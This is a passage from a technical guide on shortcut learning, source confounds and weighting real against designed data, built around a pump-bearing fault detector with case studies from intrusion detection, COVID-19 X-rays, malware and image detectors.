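The rig's recordings also differ from the others in ways unrelated to bearings. For example, the rig's motor drive may hum at a frequency that the plant's drives do not produce. A model that learned only to recognise this hum would classify all 2,000 training recordings correctly, and it would do just as well on a test set drawn from the same two sources. But the pumps in the plant lack the hum, so the model would never raise an alarm in use. It would miss all three real cases despite a false-alarm rate of zero.

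The hum is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no reliable link to it in use. Nothing in the training data favours the crack over the hum, because both separate the two classes perfectly. The model will probably rely on whichever is easier to detect. (A language model that recognises a test can also respond to where an input comes from.)

### Network attacks that one byte gave away

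In the late 1990s, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated network traffic for testing intrusion detectors, under the sponsorship of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a test bed that imitated a small government site. The researchers launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against its computers. The ordinary traffic was also artificial, but it came from different machines than the attacks did.

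Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, suspected that this separation had left traces. In many attacks, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel was one lower than in ordinary traffic. To show how much such traces could matter, they built a detector that should not have worked. It read one byte of the packet that opens a connection, recorded which values occurred in a week without attacks, and raised an alarm at any other value.

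This detector found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms when it read the third byte of the sender's address. The four best systems in the original evaluation had found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms. The detector did well because the attack-free traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so a new address usually belonged to an attacker. Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 outside addresses on a real university server, and more than half first appeared in the second half of the recordings.

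They repaired the data by keeping the simulated attacks and adding the university's traffic as background, with its time stamps shifted to match the simulation. If A is the set of values that a detector has seen for some feature, then after mixing

A(mixed) = A(simulated) ∪ A(real)

When the simulation contains few values and the real traffic contains many, the combined set of values is almost the same as the real set. The simulated background can therefore stay in the data without making new values look suspicious. The one-byte detector found none of the attacks in the mixed traffic.

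Mahoney and Chan also tested five serious detectors, four of which they had written. They counted a detection as legitimate if the feature that triggered it had a plausible connection with the attack. One of their detectors, LERAD, found 87 attacks in the simulated traffic, 49 of them legitimately (56%). In the mixed traffic it found 30, 25 of them legitimately (83%). The legitimate share rose for all five detectors, but the number of legitimate detections fell, so the simulated traffic had overstated how well even the sound parts of their methods worked.

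Mixing works only for features that the real traffic covers. The university's traffic all went to one server, whereas the simulation had 16 hosts, so mixing could not hide artefacts in destination addresses. The real traffic also contained no telnet, an old protocol for remote login, so any rule about telnet would still have depended on the simulation alone. Mahoney and Chan had to remove such rules or alter the real data. They also found 33 suspicious web requests in the supposedly normal background traffic.

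### X-rays and apps from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had large archives of ordinary chest X-rays but few from COVID-19 patients. Many trained models on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from one US hospital.

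The network did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish X-rays and testing on the others also produced a large drop, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

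To identify what the network was using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between X-rays. In one pair, giving the negative X-ray the marker from the positive one raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

Contrast and sharpness also vary with the X-ray machine and its settings, so cropping out the markers does not solve the problem. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found that both differed between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection. They trained one network on COVIDx and another on X-rays whose positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months.

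| Training data | AUROC on its own test set | AUROC on three outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Same hospitals, same months | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The network that scored lower on its own test set clearly performed better everywhere else, so a team that compared only the internal scores would have chosen the wrong network.

Shortcuts of this kind can also arise without designed data. AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps, gets about 80% of its apps from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores this will probably end up with harmless apps from one source and malicious apps from another. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, measured the effect by training two types of detector on 10,000 harmless Google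 Play apps and 1,000 malicious apps, then changing only the source of the malicious apps.

| Detector and measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, detection rate | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Drebin, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Opseqs, detection rate | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| Opseqs, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |

The address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Accuracy hardly changed because only one app in 11 was malicious. Some of the drop in the detection rate may instead have occurred because malware that gets into Google Play is harder to recognise.

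### Shortcuts in recent detectors

Datasets still contain simple shortcuts. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes one in a collection for testing detectors of AI-generated images. In a sample of 250 images from each class, all the real photographs shared one JPEG compression table and all the generated images shared another. A program could therefore separate the classes by reading the file header alone. One detector had an AUROC of 0.996, but it is impossible to tell how much of that came from compression.

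Other shortcuts have become harder to find. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes like those of McKenzie and colleagues to recognise malicious prompts. The roughly 105,000 prompts came from 18 collections, two of which Fomin merged, leaving 17 for testing. Six of the 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones.

The main probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each collection in turn for testing. Accuracy also fell on collections that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, including from 94.5% to 69.1% on one that was half of each. A second classifier identified a prompt's collection from the language model's internal activity with 96.6% accuracy.

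Fomin then looked for the features responsible. Of the 50 most influential features in one version of the probe, 14 depended on particular collections. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features took their place. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and some of it may reflect new kinds of attack. Mahoney and Chan could identify the byte that revealed an attack, but when thousands of features overlap, there may be no single feature to remove.

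### Checking for a source shortcut

The pump team can first test whether a classifier can distinguish recordings of healthy bearings on the rig from recordings of healthy bearings in production. It trains the classifier on some bearings and pumps and tests it on others. Because all the bearings are healthy, the classifier can succeed only by using differences between the sources. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the source is recognisable.

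Zhang and colleagues used a narrower version of this check that also identifies the type of difference. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, changed the contrast or sharpness of half, and trained networks to recognise the change. They then applied the networks to 943 AI-generated X-rays and 1,000 real ones, all without disease. The contrast network had an AUROC of 0.05, which separates the two sources as well as 0.95 would, but with the order reversed. A model trained on a mixture could therefore have learned to tell real X-rays from generated ones by their contrast.

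If a recording's source is recognisable, the fault detector could use it as a shortcut, but may not. To check whether it does, the team runs the finished detector on healthy rig recordings kept out of training. If the detector flags 95% of staged faults, 60% of healthy rig recordings and almost no healthy production recordings, it is responding largely to the rig. If it flags none of 59 healthy bearings on the rig, the team can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate there is below 5%.

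Next, the team tests the detector on a source that supplied no training data, such as another laboratory's rig. If it has several sources, it can leave out each one in turn, as Fomin did. A poor result suggests that the detector may rely on a shortcut. However, the detector can still do well if the shortcut also works in the new source, for example because two rigs with the same motor drive share the same hum. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 model that relied on either could pass an outside test.

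Finally, the team removes the failure signal and checks whether a model can still predict the label. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square that hid most of the lungs. They trained a network to identify which of four collections each image came from. For every pair of collections, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.999. Since the COVID-19 images all came from one collection, a model could have separated them from the rest without using any signs of the disease.

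They also trained networks to pick out the COVID-19 images while leaving one of the other collections out of training. When they tested on that collection, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.68. A model given images with the lungs hidden should score about 0.5, so this was a much fairer test than testing on the usual mixture.

For the pump, the team could record a few seconds before the shaft starts to turn. A stationary bearing gives no sign of a cracked cage, so a model that can predict the label from these seconds must be using the source. This check works only if all signs of the crack are gone. Filtering out the cage's main frequency, for example, might leave traces at other frequencies.

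### Filling the empty cells

The most direct remedy is to add designed normal examples. If the team makes 1,000 healthy recordings on the rig to match its 1,000 faulty ones, the rule "rig means fault" is right for only half of the rig's recordings. With only 100 healthy recordings, the rule would still be right for 91% of the rig's recordings, so adding a small number is not enough.

The healthy bearings need the same treatment as the damaged ones. Technicians should open the pump, fit a healthy bearing and reassemble everything, testing healthy and damaged bearings in random order. Otherwise, the model could learn to recognise a recently opened pump, or the day the technicians recorded the faults.

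Even after healthy rig recordings are added, all the production recordings in the training set are still healthy, so a model could learn to report cracks only when it detects the rig's hum. Inserting faults into production recordings addresses this, but the model may then use traces of the editing as a shortcut, as happened with the agent records of Zhao and colleagues. The team should edit healthy recordings in the same way, by inserting the signal of an undamaged bearing from the rig.

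| Background | Healthy | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Test rig | Undamaged bearing, fitted the same way | Bearing with cracked cage |
| Production | Recording with undamaged-bearing signal inserted | Recording with cracked-cage signal inserted |

With equal numbers in all four cells, neither the background nor the editing predicts the label.

Research on AI-generated images suggests that close matching can make a large difference. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) wanted a detector to learn the traces that an image generator leaves, rather than differences in size or subject. They passed each real photograph through the generator's autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, to produce a near-identical copy with the generator's traces.

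With 1,000 real and 1,000 fake training images, the detector found 83.4% of generated images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while one trained in the usual way, on separately generated images, found 46.5%. With 100,000 of each, the figures were 99.7% and 95.8%, so matching helped most when data were scarce.

The copies did not match the real photographs perfectly. Some photographs had traces of WebP compression that their copies did not inherit, and the detector learned to associate those traces with real images. Matching led the detector to rely on the right kind of evidence, but did not prepare it for a new kind. It detected only 9.6% of images from FLUX, a generator with a very different autoencoder.

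### Matching the processing

Where possible, the team should record data from both sources with the same type of sensor, sampling rate and filters, and save the recordings at the same length and in the same format. It should also remove file names, dates and serial numbers from the model's inputs. These steps take little work compared with staging faults.

Saving real and generated images in the same file format can change a test's conclusions. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that heavy compression appeared to raise one detector's AUROC by 0.022. However, the real and generated images were originally in different formats. After the researchers saved all of them at the same JPEG quality, the rise shrank to 0.011, and almost all of that came from one image generator.

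Removing one difference between the sources may leave another. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports that rebuilt copies of photographs contain more fine detail than the originals, possibly because JPEG compression had already removed some from the originals. An existing detector recognised 93% of the copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed some of their finest detail. The researchers therefore replaced the finest detail in each copy with that of the original photograph. The pump team should repeat the source-prediction check after each change and confirm that its filters have not removed signs of the crack.

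### Training for source-independent features

Engineers can try to make the model ignore the source without changing the data. In a common method, one network converts each recording into features, and a second is trained to predict the source from them. Training rewards the first network for features that help identify faults but make the source hard for the second network to predict.

This cannot work reliably when source and label coincide completely. Let Z be the features. If they contain no information about the source, they have the same distribution in both:

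P(Z | rig) = P(Z | production)

In the original training set, every rig recording is faulty and every production recording is healthy. The same equation therefore means

P(Z | fault B) = P(Z | healthy)

No classifier can use such features to do better than guessing. The hum and the crack both distinguish the rig from production, and nothing in the training data shows which to keep. If training leaves the features partly dependent on the source, some of the crack signal may survive, but so may some of the hum. For the same reason, DeGrave and colleagues rule out this family of methods for COVID-19 data in which positive and negative cases come from separate sources.

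The method can also remove useful information when source and label only partly coincide. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the language model's internal activity that best identified the collections. Accuracy on left-out collections fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, but it rose by 21.4 points on one collection of attacks and fell by 34.4 points on another. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried, including adversarial training of the kind described above, came close to closing the gap. Fomin did not try every setting, so a better version may exist.

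A safer approach is to require independence only among healthy recordings:

P(Z | rig, healthy) = P(Z | production, healthy)

The hum still differs between these two groups, so training discourages the model from using it. The crack is absent from both, so this requirement does not directly discourage the model from using the crack. The comparison requires healthy recordings from the rig, so the team should collect those before trying to train for source independence.

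## Choosing the proportions for training

A team that has faulty and healthy recordings from both sources still has to decide how much each group should influence the model. It chooses separately how many examples to collect from each source, how often to show each example during training, and how much each example counts in the loss. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

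### Collecting, showing and counting examples

Suppose the pump team trains on 1,000 staged recordings of fault B and 1 million healthy production records, leaving out the healthy rig recordings for simplicity. Faults make up 0.1% of the collection. If the team fills every batch of 100 examples with 20 faulty and 80 healthy ones, faults make up 20% of the examples used in each training step. If the team also doubles the weight of the loss on each faulty example, faults carry 40 of every 120 units of weight, or a third.

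A published "share of synthetic data" can be just as ambiguous. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) trained object detectors on a collection with ten synthetic images for every real one, but each place in a training batch had only a 50% chance of being filled with a synthetic image. Synthetic images therefore made up 91% of the collection but 50% of the images in the training batches, and each real image appeared ten times as often as each synthetic one. This method lets a team generate more synthetic images without reducing the real images' share of training.

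### Resampling and loss weights

Oversampling repeats examples from a scarce group, and undersampling leaves out examples from a common one. Both are forms of resampling. Loss weighting instead keeps every example at its original frequency and multiplies its loss by a weight.

Let f be a group's share of the data, q the share the team wants it to have, and L the average loss on that group. With loss weighting, each example gets the weight q/f. For two groups, the total is

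f₁(q₁/f₁)L₁ + f₂(q₂/f₂)L₂ = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂

Resampling the data to the shares q₁ and q₂ gives the same total. If every training step uses the whole dataset, repeating a fault 200 times has exactly the same effect as giving it a weight of 200.

Weighting and resampling have different effects when a neural network trains on small batches, as most do. To raise the share of faults from 0.1% to 20% by weighting, the team gives each fault a weight of 200. With 100 examples per batch, only about one batch in ten then contains a fault, and that batch causes a very large update to the model. With resampling, nearly every batch contains about 20 faults of ordinary weight.

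An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compared the variance of the gradients under loss weighting and resampling. A group's contribution to the variance includes a factor of q²/f with loss weighting and q with resampling. For the pump faults, these factors are 40 and 0.2, a 200-fold difference. In one of their small examples, a group that made up 60% of the population supplied only 10% of the data. Weighted training started next to the best solution but moved to a worse one within a few steps, while resampled training stayed near the best solution. This could happen even with fairly small training steps. Their proofs cover only functions of a single parameter, but they saw the same pattern in experiments on classification and regression.

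*Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that resampling loses data when it leaves examples out and takes extra computation when it repeats them. Undersampling to 20% faults would leave the pump team with 4,000 of its million healthy records. The specification allows only 10 false alarms a month, or 1 in 100,000 records, and those 4,000 records probably omit most of the odd but harmless behaviour that sets off false alarms. Drawing a fresh random selection of healthy records for each batch avoids this loss.

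### Creating new examples by interpolation

Repeating a fault adds no new information, so some teams create new examples from the ones they have. The best-known method is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which dates from 2002. It takes an example xᵢ from the scarce class, picks one of its five nearest neighbours xⱼ in the same class, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

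x(new) = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If one fault has a vibration level of 2.0 at 60 °C and its neighbour has a level of 3.0 at 70 °C, interpolating between them with λ = 0.3 gives a new fault with a level of 2.3 at 63 °C.

SMOTE suits tables of measurements better than raw signals. A blend of two vibration recordings would contain both sets of impacts, each at reduced strength, and no single damaged bearing produces such a signal. SMOTE also creates points only between existing cases, so from three real cases of fault B, it could create points only on the three lines that join them.

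*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for tabular data and reports its own benchmark. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on a score that depends on the alarm threshold, but in only 49.7% on AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, class weights did as well as SMOTE. Adjusting the threshold without resampling did better on the threshold-dependent score. SMOTE's apparent benefit with these methods therefore came largely from making the classifier more likely to raise an alarm.

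Weaker algorithms may gain more from SMOTE. The review describes a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. That benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles, class weights or adjusted thresholds, so the two results are compatible. For a modern detector, class weights or plain oversampling are the sensible first choice, although both, like SMOTE, distort the predicted probabilities.

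The team must split the data into training and test sets before resampling, whatever method it uses. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample the whole dataset first, which lets copies or blends of test cases into the training set.

### A rule for weighting real and designed cases

The team can give faults any share of training by repeating or weighting examples, but it must also divide that share between real and designed faults. A simpler problem shows what the division depends on. Suppose the team wants to estimate the average strength of a vibration in real cases of a fault, and it has n_r real cases and n_d designed ones. The strength varies with standard deviation s within each group, but the true average for designed cases differs from the true average for real cases by b, the bias.

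The team combines the two sample averages, giving weight a to the real one and 1 − a to the designed one. The real average has variance s²/n_r. The designed average has variance s²/n_d, plus a squared bias of b². Weights are squared when variances are added, and the bias shrinks in proportion to its weight, so the expected squared error is

error = a²s²/n_r + (1 − a)²(s²/n_d + b²)

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

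a s²/n_r = (1 − a)(s²/n_d + b²)

and therefore the best weight is

a = (s²/n_d + b²) / (s²/n_r + s²/n_d + b²)

The table uses s = 1, b = 0.1 and 2,500 designed cases. The designed cases alone give an error of 0.0104.

| Real cases | Best weight on real data | Error with real cases only | Error if every case counts equally | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.3333 | 0.0104 | 0.0101 |
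| 25 | 0.21 | 0.0400 | 0.0102 | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 | 0.0051 |
| 2,500 | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.0027 | 0.0004 |

As real cases accumulate, designed data should get less weight. With 25 real cases, the best weight for the designed data is about four-fifths, which cuts the error to a fifth of what the real cases achieve alone. With 2,500, the best weight is 4%, and the designed data makes little difference. Pooling all the cases equally at that point would produce nearly seven times the error of discarding the designed data.

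Dividing each source's weight under the rule by its number of cases shows that one real case should count as much as 1 + n_d b²/s² designed cases, which is 26 here. This ratio does not depend on the number of real cases, so the team can keep it fixed as real cases accumulate and the designed share shrinks. If the team makes more designed cases, however, it should reduce the weight of each one.

Making more designed cases soon stops helping. The 2,500 designed cases give the same error as about 96 real cases alone. Ten times as many would match just under 100 real cases, and no number could match more than s²/b² = 100. Better staging would help much more. If it halved the bias to 0.05, the original 2,500 would match 345 real cases.

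The team does not know the bias b. It can estimate b by subtracting the real average from the designed one, but with 25 real cases this difference has a standard error of 0.2, twice the bias in the example. Measuring such a small bias well would take thousands of real cases, and with that many, the designed cases would get little weight.

A detector also learns far more than one average. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) start from the same averaging problem, then test weighted mixtures on real tasks. In one task, they trained a film-review classifier on reviews from the target website and a second website. The best weighting did better than either source alone, whereas unweighted pooling could get worse as the second source grew. They chose the weight by measuring error on held-out real examples, which does not require knowing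 b.

### A general bound for two sources

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a result that applies to classifiers in general. A training program minimises a weighted error, with weight a on labelled examples from the target (here, production) and 1 − a on examples from another source (here, designed data). With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting classifier's error in production is at most

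ε* + 4K√(a²/β + (1 − a)²/(1 − β)) + 2(1 − a)(D/2 + E + λ)

where

K = √((2d log(2(m + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) / m)

E = 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(8/δ)) / m′)

The first term, ε*, is the lowest production error that any classifier of the chosen type can reach. The second is the uncertainty from having only m labelled examples, a share β of which come from production. It grows with d, which measures how flexible the type of classifier is. It is smallest when a = β, which means that every example counts equally. The third is the penalty for using designed data, and it disappears when a = 1.

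In the penalty, D is the measured distance between the two sources. It depends on how much the rate of disagreement between any two classifiers of the chosen type can differ between production and designed inputs. Estimating D takes only unlabelled examples, m′ from each source, and E allows for the error in that estimate. Ben-David and colleagues approximated D by training a classifier to tell the sources apart, much like the check for a recognisable rig.

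The last quantity, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both sources. If real and staged cracks need different rules, λ is large, and a detector trained on staged cracks may fail even if the recordings look very similar. Estimating λ takes many labelled real cases, and a team that had them would hardly need the designed ones. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible in their experiment on product reviews, which is plausible because words like "excellent" mean similar things for books and kitchenware. The same assumption may not hold for staged faults.

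The bound is also too loose to predict the actual error. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for it to give meaningful numbers. For some pairs of products, the distance term alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of guessing. The bound's shape was more useful than its values, since measured error rose and fell with a in roughly the way the bound does. The best value of a was also higher when there were more target reviews.

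In one illustration, with d = 1,601 and a total distance of 0.715, the bound is lowest with no weight on the other source once there are 3,130 target examples. For averages, however, Jain and colleagues find that the best weight on the other source is never quite zero. The results differ because their bias penalty contains (1 − a)², which is much smaller than the 1 − a in the bound's penalty when a is close to 1. The practical difference is small. With 2,500 real cases in the table above, keeping the designed data at its best weight reduces the error by only 4%.

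### Experiments with different mixtures

The theory predicts that adding designed data will first reduce the error and then increase it. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, derived this U-shaped curve for a broad class of models and report finding it in image classification and brain scans. In their analysis of one type of regression, the best number of synthetic examples grows more slowly than the number of real ones. For the smoothness they used as an example, multiplying the number of real examples by 100 multiplies the best number of synthetic ones by only about 33.

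The proportion of designed data that gives the lowest error varies widely between experiments. In *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, Park and Yang (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to the radio traffic of one Florida airport. They kept 673 real transmissions in every training set and added enough synthetic speech to make up 30%, 50% or 70% of the total. The 30% mixture gave the lowest word error rate on real test recordings, 21.88%, compared with 26.09% for training on real speech alone.

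Most of that gain disappeared when Park and Yang trained both versions five times with different random seeds. The average gain was 0.875 percentage points, and the mixture did better in three of the five pairs. In the original comparison, the number of aircraft callsigns transcribed correctly also fell, from 79 to 76 of 133. A transcript with a wrong callsign can assign an instruction to the wrong aircraft, so callsign accuracy mattered as well as overall word error.

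The original comparison also changed how often the model was trained on the real speech. Park and Yang kept the version of each model that did best on validation recordings, from step 100 for real speech alone and step 350 for the 30% mixture. The second model had therefore trained on the average real transmission about two and a half times as often as the first. The synthetic speech may have helped by allowing longer training before the model began to memorise the real recordings, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from what the model learned from the synthetic speech itself.

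In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026) found that a much higher share of synthetic images worked best. They trained a network to count the branches of canola plants, using 400 real photographs and 0 to 29 simulated images for each real one. The best ratio was 7 to 1, or 88% synthetic, which reduced the average error by 7.6%, from 1.069 to 0.988 branches. The error changed little up to 18 to 1, and beyond 22 to 1 it was higher than with real photographs alone. They picked the best of 30 ratios on the test set, so the 7.6% improvement is probably a little too high.

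The mixture of labels mattered more than the number of images:

| Simulated images added | Average error in branches |
|---|---|
| None | 1.069 |
| 7 per real image, with the simulator's usual branch counts | 0.988 |
| 45 per real image, with every branch count equally common | 1.700 |
| 45 per real image, with the real distribution of counts | 0.942 |
| 45 per real image, with a smoothed version of the real distribution | 0.912 |

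Once the simulated images' labels were distributed much like the real ones, the images helped more at 45 to 1 than at the "best" ratio, even though 45 to 1 is well beyond the supposed limit of 22 to 1. Modestly increasing the share of rare counts helped, but requiring at least 100 images of every count raised the error to 1.109. Darvishpour and colleagues took the real distribution from all 788 photographs, including the test set, which may have made the matched versions look better than they were. Even so, the result is a reason not to stage equal numbers of slight and severe cracks when most real cracks are slight. The team could stage mostly slight cracks, with a somewhat higher share of severe ones than production would supply.

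Other results favour less synthetic data. On several medical tasks, *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026) reports that adding 22.7% synthetic data left performance close to that of real data alone, while adding 90.9% usually made it worse. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) varied the proportions from entirely real to entirely synthetic. Every increase in the real share improved accuracy, and the first small amount of real data helped most. If the total stays the same, each synthetic example replaces a real one, so this result is little help in deciding whether to add synthetic examples to all of a team's real data.

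### Why a ratio does not carry over

The averaging rule explains much of the disagreement. With 100 real cases and 2,500 designed ones, the best weight on real data is 0.04 when there is no bias, 0.51 when the bias is 0.1, and 0.96 when the bias is 0.5. A team that copies a ratio from another task is therefore assuming that both tasks have the same bias, amount of real data and variation between cases.

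Two faults in the same pump can need different mixtures of designed and production data. One may be easy to stage realistically and common in production, while the other is neither. The ratio of faulty to healthy examples is a separate choice, because production supplies almost unlimited healthy records however good or bad the staged faults are.

### Finding the mixture by experiment

The team can find a good mixture by training detectors on different mixtures and comparing them on validation sets, which are examples kept out of training and used to choose between versions. It should fix these sets before the first run and keep a separate test set for the final result. Intharah and colleagues found that in 35 of 71 studies, researchers had chosen settings using the same data they used to report performance.

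The pump team needs at least three validation sets: real cases of fault A, staged cases of fault B from bearings that supplied no training data, and a month of ordinary production records. The team keeps the three real cases of fault B for checking the staged ones.

For each mixture, the team varies the alarm threshold and plots the detection rate for each fault against the number of false alarms in the production month. It then compares the curves at the 10 false alarms a month that the specification allows. Without this step, a mixture with more faults might look better only because it raises more alarms. These invented results vary the share of faults in each batch:

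| Faults in each batch | Fault A detected | Fault B detected (staged) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 20% | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 97% |

At 20%, the detector meets the 95% target for both faults. At 50%, it gains one point on fault B but loses five on fault A, so the team should stop at 20%. If the detector also has other tasks, such as estimating ordinary wear, the team should plot its performance on those too. Added data can harm ordinary performance, as Singla and colleagues found when they added their whole pool of photographs.

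Once the team has chosen the share of faults, it can vary the weight of real against designed cases within that share, one fault at a time. Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds, since a single run misled Park and Yang by more than three percentage points. With 100 validation cases, a difference of one or two points is only one or two cases, too few to justify choosing one setting over another.

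Jain and colleagues offer a way to shorten the search when real cases are fairly plentiful. The team trains on real data alone at several sizes, does the same with designed data, and measures how far each detector's error on real cases exceeds the lowest achievable error. If R_r and R_d are these excess errors, the predicted excess for a mixture is

(1 − a)²R_d(∞) + [(1 − a)²(R_d(n_d) − R_d(∞))^(1/β) + a²R_r(n_r)^(1/β)]^β

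Here R_d(∞) is the excess that would remain with unlimited designed data, and β (not the β in the earlier bound) describes how quickly the error falls as real data accumulate. With β = 1, the formula has the same form as the averaging rule, with R_d(∞) in place of b². The predictions fitted well for text, images and cancer records. The method could work for fault A, but three cases of fault B are too few to fit a curve.

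### Training on failures without causing new ones

After release, the detector's own mistakes in production become a new kind of training example. Retraining on these alone can make the model worse at what it already does well. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Fastino Labs that guards against this. In this system, a large language model examines a smaller model's failures, builds a training set, retrains the smaller model and decides whether to keep the result.

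The training set has three parts:

- Corrected failures make up 40% to 60%.
- Hard negatives make up 25% to 35%. These are inputs that resemble a failure but have a different correct answer.
- Examples from the previous training set make up 10% to 20%, so that the model does not forget them.

For the pump, the first part would be faults the detector missed, and the second would include healthy records that look like those faults. Each retraining starts from the original base model, so the team can undo an update by going back to the earlier dataset. The system accepts a new model only if the model scores well on the failures and gets no more than two previously correct examples wrong.

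In one trial, a small model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. The system retrained it on 1,254 examples, after which the model got 450 of those 453 right, along with 197 of 198 requests it had previously sorted correctly. The system then added 17 examples aimed at the remaining errors, but the score on the 453 dropped from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it went back to the earlier version.

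Atreja and colleagues summarise this trial as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all the requests and the second only the earlier failures. Corrected versions of those failures were also in the training data, so 99.3% measures how well the model learned those corrections, and new requests may be harder. The check for new mistakes covered only 198 requests and found one. If those requests were a random sample, that result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 2.4%, or about 60 new errors among the 2,546 requests the model had previously handled correctly.

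A controlled test on mathematics problems supports filtering out bad records more clearly than it supports the recipe as a whole. Retraining on everything, including corrupted questions, gave 64.4% accuracy on 572 test problems. Training only on clean examples gave 71.2%, and the full system reached 72.2%, a lead of about six problems over clean examples alone. The pump team would do well to copy the system's rule of rejecting updates that cause new errors, but it should check far more than 198 records. Because its limit is 10 false alarms per million, it needs at least a month of records.

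### Reducing designed data over time

How quickly the designed data lose weight depends on how fast real cases arrive. Suppose the team has 2,500 designed examples of each fault, with a bias of 0.1, and trains on every real case.

| Real cases in training | Best weight on designed data | Average wait for fault A | Average wait for fault B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 79% | 8 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 49% | 1 month | 17 years |
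| 2,500 | 4% | 25 months | 417 years |

The team could stop using almost all of its designed examples of fault A within about two years, but it would need staged cracks to train for fault B for the life of the plant. In practice, collecting enough real cases for training would take longer, because some must go into the validation and test sets.

The same calculation applies to each operating condition within a fault. Only 2% of the pump records come from high-speed running, so if fault A is equally common at all speeds, the team would collect about two real cases of it a month at high speed. After 25 months it would have about 50, and designed cases should still get about two-thirds of the weight at that speed. The team should therefore reduce designed data separately for each condition in the specification, starting with those that production covers best. When it removes staged faults, it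 should remove healthy rig recordings in the same proportion. Otherwise, whether a recording came from the rig will again help predict its label, with rig recordings now more likely to be healthy.

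## Correcting scores and alarm thresholds for the production base rate

The pump team's detector gives every record a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability of a fault. Suppose the team trained it on equal numbers of healthy records and records of fault A, but fault A occurs in only 1 in 10,000 production records. The scores will then be far too high in production, even if the detector correctly ranks the records from least to most likely to be faulty.

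This is a problem of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a detector is well calibrated, about 30% of the records it scores 0.3 are faulty. A detector that is well calibrated for its training mixture can be badly calibrated for production.

### Deriving the correction

The correction is easiest to derive in odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. For a record x, Bayes' rule gives

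P(fault | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | fault) / P(x | healthy)] × [P(fault) / P(healthy)]

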